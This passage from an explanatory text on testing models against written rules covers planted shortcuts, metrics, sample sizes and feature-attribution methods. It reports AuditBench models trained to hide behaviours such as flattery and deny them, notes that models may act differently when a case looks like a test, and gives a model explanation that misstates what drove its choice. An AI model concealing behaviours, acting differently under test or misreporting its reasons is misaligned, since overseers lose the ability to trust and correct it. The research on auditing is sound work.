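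Mutation testing starts from an existing program or a list of faults, so it can miss a requirement that nobody thought of. *Beyond Coverage and Kill Scores* (Paul and Holmes, 2026) measured how often this happens in ten popular Java libraries. A language model extracted 20,729 expected behaviours from the documentation and code of 8,922 methods (small units of a program), then compared each behaviour with the existing tests. After correcting for the model's mistakes, Paul and Holmes estimated that at least 17.5% of the behaviours had no test.

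One method should return the same empty list-like object on every call. Its only test checks that the object is empty. That test runs every line of the method, but it would still pass if a later change made the method return a new empty object each time.

Of the methods with a perfect mutation score, 29.6% had at least one untested behaviour. Automatic test generators did no better. On four of the libraries, the two main tools that Paul and Holmes tried left 20.6% and 27.1% of behaviours untested. These estimates rely on a language model to interpret the documentation, and people confirmed only about 71% of the gaps it reported, but the 17.5% figure already accounts for that.

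To find requirements that a suite of dedicated test sets doesn't test, one can go through the written specification line by line and list the cases that test each requirement, including the exceptions. If no cases test the purpose condition in Dutch tort law, for instance, a high mutation score on the other conditions won't show that those cases are missing.

### Training models with planted shortcuts

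Unlike a hand-written program, a trained model may follow a rule only roughly, so researchers also test a suite on models they have trained to rely on a known shortcut and check whether it detects the shortcut.

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) copied some texts from sets of film reviews and online comments, inserted artificial marker words into the copies, and labelled the copies according to the markers. The label depended on a single marker in one version and on the order of two markers in another. They trained one model on the original texts and another on the same texts plus the copies, which made the data 20% larger. Then they tested both models on a set where only the markers gave the answer.

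The models with the planted shortcut scored at least 99.7% on that set, while the others scored 50%, which is chance. A high score on this set shows that the model uses the rival rule. On the ordinary test sets, the planted shortcut lowered average accuracy by at most 0.6 points, so it would have been hard to detect from those sets.

Testing on sound models is just as necessary as testing on faulty ones, because a detection method that flags every model will catch every shortcut. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained image classifiers with and without a planted cue, such as a hospital tag on X-rays of one age group. To measure a model's reliance on the tag, they added it to images that the model had placed in other groups and counted how many moved to the tagged group. They called a model faulty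 if more than 85% moved, and normal if fewer than 10% did for every cue they tested. They then used these models to test explanation methods, which were unreliable at finding a shortcut that the user didn't already suspect.

Planted faults can also vary in strength. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), the researchers trained 17 networks, each with a coloured patch on a different share of the dog pictures, from 0% to 100%. They then put the patch on pictures of ships to see whether the networks called them dogs. A tester can use such a series to find the weakest fault that a suite detects.

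*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides what is probably the largest collection of language models with planted faults. Each of its 56 models has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation, and was further trained not to admit it. An AI agent that didn't know the behaviour questioned each model and made ten guesses. With chat alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. This rose to 58.0% with the best additional tool, which generated varied texts for the model to complete.

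This is harder than running a targeted suite, whose author already has a particular fault in mind. But success depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues planted the behaviour. With the best tool, the agent succeeded in over 80% of runs on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, and much less often on models that had learned it from example conversations. A detection rate for one kind of planted fault may therefore be a poor guide to how often faults that arise in normal training would be detected.

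For the welfare benefit, a tester can train several networks on cases labelled with a rule that omits age, so using age does not help them fit the labels. The suite should flag these networks on the age set and pass other networks whose response curves are correct.

### Separating an unfamiliar format from a missing ability

A sound suite can still produce a failure that is hard to interpret. A model may fail on letters about age because it doesn't apply the age condition, or because it has never seen such letters. Liu and colleagues proposed inoculation by fine-tuning to investigate this. The tester trains the model a little further on a small sample of the test cases, then measures it again on the remaining test cases and on the ordinary test set. There are three main outcomes:

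- The model now does well on both. Its original training data probably lacked such cases, and this kind of model can learn them.
- Neither score changes. The model probably has a weakness that a few more examples won't fix.
- The ordinary score falls. The test cases differ from the ordinary ones in some way that pulls the model in a new direction.

Liu and colleagues tried this on five test sets for natural language inference and one for reading comprehension, with two small neural networks for each task.

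| Test set | What is unusual about the cases | Result of further training |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | "and true is true" added to the second sentence | Gap nearly closed, ordinary score stayed high |
| Negation | "and false is not true" added to the second sentence | Gap nearly closed, ordinary score stayed high |
| Spelling | A misspelt word | Little change in either score |
| Length | "and true is true" added five times to the first sentence | Little change in either score |
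| Numbers | Pairs about quantities | Gap closed, ordinary score fell substantially |
| Reading comprehension | A misleading sentence added at the end of the passage | About 60% of the gap closed, ordinary score fell |

On the first two sets, one of the networks closed more than 90% of the gap with only 100 examples, less than 0.03% of its original training data. Its earlier failure was therefore weak evidence about how well it understood negation. In the reading task, the networks probably learned to ignore the last sentence. Liu and colleagues doubted the result for numbers because a network is unlikely to learn arithmetic from so few examples. They therefore looked for the regularities described above.

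Recovery after further training is ambiguous because the model may have got used to the format, learned the condition, or found a regularity in the test set. *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) discusses the last possibility. In *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021), training on 100 to 300 altered examples improved results on altered cases but lowered them on the original test sets.

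Dedicated test sets make the third outcome more likely. Every claimant in the age set meets the other five conditions, so a model trained further on that set alone could learn that only age matters. The tester should mix in ordinary cases.

A variation would help show whether the model is failing because of the new format or the age condition. The tester trains the model further on letters in the new format, all from claimants well above pensionable age, some of whom fail other conditions. These letters can teach the format but not the age condition. If the model then does well on the age set, the format was probably the problem.

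If 100 examples are enough to teach the original model the age condition, its developers can repair it easily, but it will keep deciding claims wrongly until they do. The method also requires permission to retrain the model, which a tester with only black-box access may not have.

### Checking the cases with people

A program can check a table of claimants, but somebody has to read the letters. A good procedure is to give each letter to a reader who doesn't know which condition it tests, ask for the claimant's age, capital and other details, and then have a program apply the rule to the answers. This catches wrong labels and letters that accidentally fail a second condition, and it shows whether each letter states the facts clearly.

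When labelling requires judgement, two people should label the cases independently before discussing them. Testers often report the labellers' agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). In the Java study, two authors labelled 100 extracted behaviours as valid or invalid and reached a kappa of 0.77. If chance agreement were 50%, they would have agreed on about 88% of the behaviours.

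Paul and Holmes also show how to check a set too large to read in full. A second language model accepted 19,829 of the behaviours and rejected 900. Paul and Holmes then checked 50 from each group by hand and found that 48 of the accepted behaviours and 14 of the rejected ones were valid. Weighting these shares by group size, they estimated that 93.1% of all the behaviours were valid. A simple random sample of 100 would have included only about four rejected behaviours.

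A human baseline, the score that people get on the same cases, shows whether the cases are answerable. Linguists averaged 97% on HANS, which is good evidence that its sentences were clear. People's mistakes shouldn't change a label that follows from a written rule, but they show which letters to reread. If experienced benefits officers often get a letter wrong, its wording is a likely cause.

All these checks contribute to construct validity, the degree to which a test's score is evidence about what the test is meant to measure. The term comes from psychology, where researchers can't observe traits such as personality directly. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences.

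| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what they measured | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Compared results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

The review covers papers up to 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies published on their own. Its reviewers agreed only moderately when two of them assessed the same paper, so small differences between these figures mean little.

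Bean and colleagues recommend measuring any additional skills that a test requires. About a fifth of the benchmarks demanded a particular output format, which can be difficult to produce. In a test of grade-school mathematics, a model that reasons soundly may still fail because it misreads the problem or makes an arithmetic mistake. For the age set, the tester can ask the model to state each claimant's age and sex. If it misreads them, its wrong decisions don't show that it lacks the age condition. The tester can also accept the answer in any clear form, or let the model try again after a formatting error.

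### Adding realistic context

Even a clean, well-labelled suite may give results that don't carry over to real use. Karvonen and Marks (2025) found an example in hiring, reported in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They asked language models whether to interview candidates whose résumés were identical except for names suggesting a Black or white, male or female candidate. This is an invariance test, since the name should not affect the decision. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, and they averaged the results across these instructions.

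In the simple version, these instructions worked, and differences in interview rates were close to zero. Karvonen and Marks then added the employer's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With details about Meta, the gap for the openly available Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 to 11 percentage points. Racial gaps of 6 to 9 points appeared in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Across all the experiments, the averaged gaps reached 12 points and consistently favoured Black over white candidates and women over men.

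Small changes to the task had effects that were hard to predict. When the three commercial models had to explain their reasoning before answering, the gap under Meta's description disappeared. It returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's language about diversity was responsible, but removing those phrases made little difference.

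Even the realistic version was simplified. It usually had no detailed job description, and it didn't cover the rest of a hiring process. Newer models have replaced the ones tested, so the numbers don't describe current systems. But the experiment shows that a model can pass an invariance test in a bare setting and fail the same test once the prompt resembles real use.

A tester of the welfare model can therefore run each isolated case twice, once as a short letter and once inside a full claim file with the office's usual instructions. The full file also looks less like a test, and some models can behave differently when a case looks like a test. Both cases in a minimal pair need the same file, so that only the deciding fact differs.

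Realistic instructions can also make a test uninformative. Under the "top 10%" instruction, Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly every candidate, so the test could show little about whether names affected its decisions. Karvonen and Marks used the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet for that part instead. After adding context, the tester should first confirm that the model still accepts some claimants and rejects others.

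## Scoring the suite and reading the results

A score on a dedicated test set means little until the tester compares it with the scores that known rules earn on the same cases. In their 2021 replication, for example, Steging and colleagues trained networks like Bench-Capon's on mixed-failure data, first with 2,400 cases, as in 1993, and then with 50,000. They repeated each experiment 50 times with newly generated data. The table shows the average scores of the networks with one hidden layer, followed by the scores of two reference programs from the previous section.

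| | Ordinary test set | Single-failure data | Age set | Distance set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networks trained on 2,400 cases | 98.97% | 72.39% | 52.14% | 50.05% |
| Networks trained on 50,000 cases | 99.80% | 80.98% | 60.22% | 64.44% |
| Program that ignores age and distance | 99.77% | 83.3% | 42.5% | 50% |
| Program that applies the full rule | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On the ordinary test set, the networks trained on more data score about 99.8%, and a program that ignores age and distance scores 99.77%. The networks' score is therefore no evidence that they use either condition, even though it is close to 100%. The networks trained on less data make over four times as many mistakes on this test set as the program does (1.03% against 0.23%), so they have probably not fully learned the four easier conditions either.

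Any rule that uses only one of the two features, or neither, scores 50% on the distance set. The response curves help distinguish these rules. Steging and colleagues report a pattern similar to the one from 1993, when the output stayed near 1 at every distance, so the networks trained on 2,400 cases were accepting nearly everyone.

The networks have learned that age matters a little, but nothing close to the actual condition. Their age scores are higher than the 42.5% that a program ignoring age would get. If they accepted every claimant of pensionable age, they must also have rejected about 17% of those who were too young to score 52.14%. A program with a pensionable age of 15 would score 52.5%. With 50,000 training cases, the share of too-young claimants rejected rises to about 31%, and a program with pensionable ages of 20 for women and 25 for men would score almost the same as the networks.

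The single-failure scores suggest that the networks also make errors on the four "easy" conditions. The networks trained on 50,000 cases scored 80.98%, so if they accepted every eligible claimant, they also accepted 38% of the ineligible ones. Errors on age and distance account for about 23 of those 38 percentage points, assuming the same error rates as on the dedicated sets. The other 15 would then come from the easy conditions, which means the networks accepted about one in five of the claimants who failed one of them. Contributions are the most likely source, since that condition combines five features, but Steging and colleagues built dedicated sets only for age and distance.

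Steging and colleagues also trained networks on a simpler benefit with only the age and distance conditions and no irrelevant features. Networks with two hidden layers, trained on 50,000 mixed-failure cases, averaged 99.88% on the age set and 98.14% on the distance set. This suggests that such networks can represent both conditions, and that they scored low in the full task because other failures in the training data hid those conditions.

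### Equal accuracy with opposite faults

On the imputability set for Dutch tort law, a model that always finds a duty to pay scores 87.5%, because only 16 of the 128 cases are negative. Steging and colleagues trained networks on a sample that covered about 35% of the 1,024 possible cases. The last column of the table assumes that the networks got all 112 positive cases right, which fits their reported average output of 1 on those cases.

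| Hidden layers | Ordinary test set | Imputability set | Share of the 16 negative cases that must be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.45% | 91.22% | 70% |
| 2 | 99.03% | 94.38% | 45% |
| 3 | 98.23% | 91.45% | 68% |

Scores of 91–94% look respectable, but they are only 4–7 points above the score for always saying "yes".

Steging and colleagues also report that the networks with three hidden layers had an average output of 0.875 on the negative cases, and conclude that these networks got 87.5% of them wrong. That conflicts with their reported accuracy of 91.45%, because getting 14 of the 16 negative cases wrong would leave at most 114 of the 128 cases right, or 89.1%. Treating 0.875 as an average of uncertain outputs doesn't resolve the conflict. If outputs above 0.5 count as "yes" and 68% of the negative cases are wrong, the average can't exceed about 0.84.

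The figures for unlawfulness conflict too. An average output of 0.018 on the negative cases means that at most about 4% of them can be wrong, but the accuracy of 92.96% implies about 21%. Both averages may be mistakes. An output of 0.18 would fit the unlawfulness accuracy much better, and the other average, 0.875, equals the share of positive cases in the imputability set. The main finding still holds in a weaker form, because the accuracy figures imply that these networks predicted a duty to pay in about two thirds of the cases where nobody was answerable for the act.

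Reporting the errors separately for each correct answer avoids this confusion. Let *TP* and *TN* be the numbers of correct "yes" and "no" answers, *FP* the number of cases wrongly accepted, and *FN* the number wrongly rejected. The main measures are:

- wrongly accepted share = *FP* / (*FP* + *TN*)
- wrongly rejected share = *FN* / (*FN* + *TP*)
- balanced accuracy = 1 − the average of those two shares
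- Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*))

The Matthews coefficient is the ordinary correlation between the model's answers and the correct ones. It is 1 for a perfect model, around 0 for guessing, and −1 for a model that is always wrong. When a model gives the same answer to every case, the formula divides zero by zero, so testers usually record the result as 0.

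The next table applies these measures to three possible models on the imputability set.

| Model | Accuracy | Wrongly accepted (of 16) | Wrongly rejected (of 112) | Balanced accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always finds a duty to pay | 87.5% | 16 | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| Mostly ignores imputability | 91.4% | 11 | 0 | 65.6% | 0.53 |
| Is slightly too strict | 91.4% | 0 | 11 | 95.1% | 0.73 |

The last two models have the same accuracy but opposite faults. The model that mostly ignores imputability resembles the networks with three hidden layers. The strict model never predicts a duty to pay when nobody is answerable, but it misses about a tenth of the real duties.

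The Matthews coefficient still depends on the mix of cases. If the tester repeated each negative case seven times to balance the set, the coefficient for the model that mostly ignores imputability would drop from 0.53 to 0.43 without any change in the model's behaviour. The two error shares would stay the same, so they are better to report first.

### Scoring pairs

If the suite consists of minimal pairs, the tester can score each "yes" case and its matching "no" case together, which gives four possible results.

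| Answer to the "yes" case | Answer to the "no" case | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The model responds correctly to the change |
| Yes | Yes | The model ignores the condition or treats it as met |
| No | No | Something in both cases puts the model off, such as the format, or it is too strict |
| No | Yes | The model uses the condition backwards |

The usual score is the share of pairs with both answers right. A model that always gives the same answer scores zero, and one that guesses at random scores 25%. A model that is right on 75% of each kind of case could get both answers right in anywhere from 50% to 75% of pairs, so accuracy on single cases doesn't determine the pair score.

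Counting the wrong pairs by type also shows how the model failed. In *DiagnosticIQ*, De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can choose the right repair when a monitoring rule detects a fault in industrial equipment. The best model scored 73.6% on the main questions. When the researchers inverted a condition in the rule, which made the original repair wrong, the best model still chose that repair 63% of the time. Accuracy alone on the altered questions would not have shown whether the model was still choosing the original repair or was confused by the new wording.

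The number of changed answers in an invariance test needs a baseline, because a language model may change its answer even when the question stays the same. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), models answered six wordings of each multiple-choice question and gave at least two different answers in 15–30% of cases. Also asking the original wording six times would show how much of that variation is random.

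### Reading a response curve

A score also can't show where a model's cut-off lies. On the age set, with its 40 combinations of age and sex, all of these models score 95%:

- one that accepts women from 50 instead of 60
- one that accepts both women and men five years too early
- one that accepts both women and men five years too late.

A response curve distinguishes them. The tester should check the age at which the output rises, how sharply it rises, and whether the curves for men and women are five years apart. If the model returns only "yes" or "no", the tester can plot the share of claimants with varied backgrounds who are accepted at each age.

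Averaging can distort the curves. Steging and colleagues plotted the mean output of 50 separately trained networks. If each network switched sharply from 0 to 1, but at a different age between 30 and 60, the average would rise gradually across those 30 years even though no single network did. Plotting a few individual networks alongside the average would show whether the error is a gradual rise within each network or sharp switches at different ages.

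### How many cases are enough

You need very few cases to tell whether a model ignores a condition completely. For example, if it clearly rejects a handful of claimants who fail only the age condition, it isn't ignoring age. Showing that a model rarely makes a mistake takes far more cases.

Suppose a model fails on a share *p* of all the cases that the tester might have drawn. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a perfect score at 95% confidence:

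*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

Doctors call this the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for trials of more than 30 patients in which nobody had the suspected side effect. A model that passes 300 independent cases could still fail about 1% of the time. A model that gets eight letters about age right, one for each age-and-sex case near the cut-offs, could still fail as much as 31% of the time.

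Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied the same calculation to tests that try to make language models produce harmful answers. One widely used set has 520 prompts, so a perfect result puts an upper bound of 0.57%, or about one in 174, on the failure rate. A model that failed once in a thousand prompts would have a 59% chance of passing the whole set. Reducing that chance below 5% would take almost 3,000 prompts.

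The bound applies only to cases like those tested. As Kaur points out, a model's failures could all occur on a kind of input that the test almost never includes but users send constantly. If every letter in the suite is in good English, a perfect score does not bound the failure rate for letters in poor English.

When a model makes some mistakes, the tester can report an interval around the failure rate. A common formula, *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), works badly for small numbers. With two failures in 50 cases, it gives a range from −1.4% to 9.4%, and with no failures, the range has zero width. The Wilson interval avoids both problems. For two failures in 50, it runs from 1.1% to 13.5%. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) includes it in a free software library for analysing test results.

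Some test sets need no interval. The 128 imputability cases are all the cases that exist for that condition, so a deterministic network's score on them is exact. The bounds above are for sets that represent a larger population, such as all the letters that claimants might write.

Comparing two models on the same suite takes fewer cases than measuring either one precisely, because both face the same easy and hard cases. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore recommends calculating the difference on each case before averaging. For right-or-wrong answers, only the cases that exactly one model gets right affect this difference. Suppose a new version of a model fixes 12 old errors but makes four new ones. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time, so the evidence of an improvement is weak.

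### Why a thousand letters from one template are not a thousand cases

All these calculations assume that the cases are independent. A program can generate 1,000 letters from one template by varying the names, ages and amounts, but if the model misreads the template's wording, it may get nearly all the letters wrong for the same reason.

The design effect measures the loss. If each template produces *m* cases, and the results of two cases from the same template have a correlation of *ρ*, then:

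design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

effective number of cases = actual number / design effect

A thousand fillings of one template give about as much information as ten independent cases, even if the correlation *ρ* between their results is only 0.1. Writing a million would hardly help, because the effective number of cases per template can never exceed 1/*ρ*.

Real correlations can be much higher. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a small mathematics model on school problems generated from templates and found a correlation of about 0.74 between versions of the same problem. He repeatedly drew 100 problems and measured how much the model's score varied between draws.

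| How Qiu chose the 100 problems | Standard deviation of the score | How often a standard 95% interval contained the true score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 from each of 100 templates | 2.7 points | 99% |
| 2 from each of 50 templates | 3.9 points | 92% |
| 5 from each of 20 templates | 6.6 points | 69% |
| 10 from each of 10 templates | 9.2 points | 51% |

The standard intervals stayed about equally wide in every row, so nothing in the results themselves would warn a tester who ignored the templates.

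Published test sets often have this structure. The 6,690 questions in *DiagnosticIQ* come from 118 expert rules, and De Silva and colleagues estimate that they are equivalent to about 130 independent questions. Accounting for this raises the margin of error from about one point to about 7.5, so the three best models, which score within a point of each other, cannot be distinguished. The HANS sentences described earlier have only five templates for each combination of rival rule and correct answer. The age set in the welfare experiments has 40,000 claimants but only 40 combinations of age and sex.

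If the suite has many templates, the tester can correct the interval with clustered standard errors, which treat each template as a group. Miller found that this tripled the standard error for a reading test with several questions on each passage. The method is unreliable when there are few groups. Qiu tested a related correction, which resamples whole groups, on 40 programming tasks from a single software project. The resulting intervals never contained the true score. Intervals based on a correlation estimated from earlier results worked well in the same situation.

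For the welfare benefit, it is better to write 50 letter templates in different styles and use each for a few claimants than to write one and fill it in 1,000 times.

### Testing many conditions at once

A suite with many test sets will sometimes flag a condition by chance. If the tester accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm on each of six conditions, and the tests are independent, the risk of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^6, or about 26%. With 20 conditions it is 64%.

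Holm's method keeps the overall risk of any false alarm at or below 5%. For each condition, the tester calculates a *p*-value, the probability of a result at least as bad if the model had no real fault there, and sorts these values from smallest to largest. With six conditions, the smallest must be no more than 0.05/6, the next no more than 0.05/5, and so on. The tester flags conditions in this order, stopping at the first whose *p*-value exceeds its limit. For long lists, the tester can use the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged conditions instead of the chance of any false alarm.

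Chandrahas used Holm's method to reanalyse a published ranking of nine language models on a test with about 14,000 questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking (0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points) were statistically significant at the usual 5% level when tested alone, but not after the correction for all 36 possible comparisons.

The correction matters when the tester claims that a particular condition is missing. It isn't needed for the claim that the model's failure rate is below a fixed limit on every condition, because that claim requires the model to pass every test. If the model is really over the limit on one condition, it has at most a 5% chance of passing that test, and so at most a 5% chance of passing them all. A stricter threshold also makes a suite meant to find faults miss more real faults. Retesting any flagged condition on new cases is often a better way to remove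 false alarms.

### Variation between training runs

Two networks trained in the same way can differ in which conditions they use. Across the 50 repetitions with 50,000 training cases, the accuracy of Steging and colleagues' one-layer networks had a standard deviation of 0.03 points on ordinary cases and 3.87 points on the age set. In the tort-law experiment with less training data, the networks with three hidden layers varied by 0.72 points on ordinary cases and by 5.33 on the unlawfulness set.

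These differences come from the random starting values of each network and from the newly generated data. A suite result therefore applies to only one trained model. If the developers retrain it, even with the same program and similar data, the tester has to run the suite again.

A claim about a training method, such as "networks trained on mixed-failure data don't learn the age condition", needs several training runs. The standard deviation across runs describes how much individual networks differ. Dividing it by the square root of the number of runs gives the uncertainty of the average, which is about half a point for the age score of 60.22% over 50 runs. Repeating training takes little compute for a network with 800 parameters but is seldom practical for a large language model, so most suites can support conclusions about only one trained version of the model.

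### Variation between repeated answers

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same letter can receive different decisions on different tries. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Miller advises against lowering it to zero just to get steadier scores, because that changes the behaviour under test. Lowering it may not remove the failures either. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), models still gave unsafe answers about 5.5% of the time at temperature zero. The tester should use the settings that the finished system will use.

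Repeating each case helps only up to a point. If the tester averages *K* answers to each of *n* cases, the variance of the overall score is:

(variance between cases + average variance within a case / *K*) / *n*

More repetitions shrink only the second part. In Miller's worked example, where the cases range evenly from impossible to certain, asking twice reduces the variance by a third and asking four times by half, but no number of repetitions can reduce it by more than two thirds. Repeated answers are also strongly correlated. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of the same item by one model provided only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured correlations of 0.59 to 0.95 on programming tasks. A tester collecting 1,000 answers will usually learn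 more by asking about 500 letters twice each than about 50 letters 20 times each.

Repetition also measures consistency. Suppose two models are each right 97% of the time, but one always fails on the same 3% of letters, while the other has a 3% chance of failing on any letter each time. If a model must answer correctly four times in a row to pass a letter, the first model still scores 97%, but the second scores 0.97^4, or 88.5%. With 16 tries, the second model's score falls to 61%.

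*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applied this stricter standard to 18 current models. The test has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them, grouped into families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96–98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across both repeated tries and the variants in a family, those five averaged 85.8%, with scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. Each of the five could answer at least one question in every family, so their failures were lapses on tasks they could sometimes do.

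The fall combines random variation in the models' answers with differences between the questions, so it doesn't show how large the random variation is. A model that always failed the same 3% of questions, each in a different family, would fail 12% of the families without ever changing an answer. Kelly and colleagues also built the families around questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong, so the failure rates are probably higher than they would be for easy questions in general.

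For the welfare letters, the tester should report the average score and the consistent score separately. The average estimates how many claimants get the right decision. The consistent score shows how many of them get it regardless of chance, which matters to an office that has to treat identical claims alike.

The tester must also say what each percentage counts. Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's report on its language model Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had produced at least one harmful answer. That is 1.2% of the prompts, but readers can't work out what share of the 1,640 answers were harmful, and that share is closer to what a user would experience.

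## What feature-importance methods and models' own explanations add

Writing down the conditions and building cases for each one takes a lot of work. A tester might hope to avoid this work by finding out which features drive the model's answers, or by asking the model for its reasons. Unlike a test suite, either approach can reveal something that nobody thought to list.

### What SHAP and LIME compute

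SHAP and LIME are widely used methods for explaining a single output of a black-box model. Each gives every feature of the case a number, positive if the feature pushed the output towards "entitled" and negative if it pushed the output towards "not entitled".

LIME makes many altered copies of a case, records the model's output for each, and fits a weighted sum of a few features to those outputs. The weights describe how the model behaves on cases close to the original.

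SHAP is based on Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Let *v*(*S*) be the model's average output when only the features in the set *S* have the values they have in this case, and the rest come from other cases. With *n* features, the contribution of feature *i* is:

*φᵢ* = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

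The sum covers every set *S* that leaves out *i*. In words, SHAP reveals the features one at a time, measures how much the expected output changes when feature *i* is revealed, and averages this change over all possible orders. The contributions add up to the difference between the output being explained and the model's average output. The 64 features of the welfare benefit have about 1.8 × 10^19 subsets, so the software has to estimate the contributions.

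### Right features, wrong rule

In *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij tested whether these methods would have exposed the conditions that the welfare networks missed. They averaged the SHAP contributions over 500 ordinary test cases and ranked the features. They also looked at 120 LIME explanations of single cases, which agreed with the SHAP results.

SHAP gave a useful warning about the networks trained on 2,400 mixed-failure cases. Sex and patient type were missing from the top 20 features, and distance ranked no higher than the irrelevant features. SHAP would also have shown a tester with no list of conditions which other features mattered, which is impressive when 52 of the 64 are noise.

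With 50,000 training cases, the importance chart no longer gave a warning. Every relevant feature except sex now had high importance, and a tester could easily dismiss the low value for sex because it matters only for claimants aged 60 to 64. Yet these networks scored only 64.44% on the distance set. Networks trained on 2,400 single-failure cases scored 85.77% on it, but a tester who had only the two charts would have had no reason to prefer them. Sex was low again in their chart, and Steging and colleagues also remark on a low value for age.

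A feature can influence a model's output even if the model uses it wrongly. Steging and colleagues conclude that SHAP and LIME can expose a faulty rule but can't show that a rule is sound.

A low value is also ambiguous. One of the explained cases is the 84-year-old wife of an out-patient, from the seven cases above, whom a network trained on 50,000 cases correctly accepted. Her sex had little influence, rightly, because she is past both pensionable ages. Distance and patient type also had little influence, although she would lose the benefit if she lived 20 miles from the hospital. The tester needs the rule to distinguish the harmless low value from the worrying ones, because the chart doesn't show the difference.

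### When one feature reverses another's effect

In 1993, Bench-Capon tried a simpler way of ranking features. He swapped the inputs and outputs, training a network to produce the 64 features from the answer. For the answer "entitled", the output should be about 0.5 for a feature that makes no difference and closer to 0 or 1 for one that does.

| Feature | Output for "entitled" |
|---|---|
| Claimant is the spouse | 0.995 |
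| Absent from the UK | 0.016 |
| Capital | 0.118 |
| Age | 0.779 |
| Two irrelevant features | 0.776 and 0.720 |
| Sex (man = 1) | 0.354 |
| In-patient | 0.409 |
| Distance | 0.56 |

The method missed distance and patient type, which came out close to 0.5, because neither carries any information about eligibility without the other.

Another weakness of the inverted network is that it describes the data rather than the original networks. Its output for age is roughly the average age of entitled claimants, scaled from 0 to 1, so age looks important even though two of the three original networks barely responded to it.

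SHAP does better here because it considers features in combination. Suppose the four combinations of patient type and near or far are equally common, and every claimant meets the other five conditions. A model that applies the distance condition correctly then has an average output of 0.5. Revealing only the distance or only the patient type leaves the expected output at 0.5, but revealing both moves it to 0 or 1. SHAP splits that change of 0.5 equally between the two features, so each contribution has a magnitude of 0.25.

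For a model that applies the condition exactly backwards, accepting everyone it should reject and vice versa, the same calculation again gives 0.25 for each feature. A chart of average importance would look identical for the two models, although one scores 100% on the distance set and the other scores zero. The signs of the contributions differ in individual cases, but to tell which signs are right, the tester needs the correct answers, which a dedicated test set supplies.

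### What a model's stated reasons are worth

Language models can explain their answers in words, and these explanations could in principle describe how features combine. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what drove the answer. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) measures faithfulness by comparing a concept's effect on the model's answer, found by changing that concept in the question, with how often the model's explanations cite it.

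*Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) tests models' explanations in a case where the true reasons are known. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to imitate 100 imaginary people, each of whom chose between options of one kind, such as flats. Each person weighed five attributes, with weights drawn at random between −100 and 100. The models saw examples of the choices but never the weights. The researchers then estimated the weights behind each model's new choices and asked the model to report them.

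The reported and actual weights had a correlation of 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for the smaller model. Without the training on choices, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so the models weren't just guessing what people usually like. Training the models to report weights raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75, measured on people whose weights were not used in that training. The models had some real self-knowledge, but a correlation of 0.54 accounts for only about 29% of the variation in the weights. The task was also easy to describe, since a weighted sum has no cut-offs and no features that reverse each other's effects.

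Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, make the strongest argument for using models' own explanations. They used 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differ in one or two recorded facts. Other language models had to predict a model's answer to the second case from its answer to the first. Across 18 models, also showing the predictors the model's explanation removed 11% to 37% of their prediction errors. Explanations from a different model that had given the same answer helped slightly less.

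However, 5–15% of the explanations misled all five predicting models. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car go straight and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, and explained that it preferred not to intervene. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved, again sparing the women. Explanations that are useful on average can still be wrong about the condition being tested.

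#### Changing the stated reason

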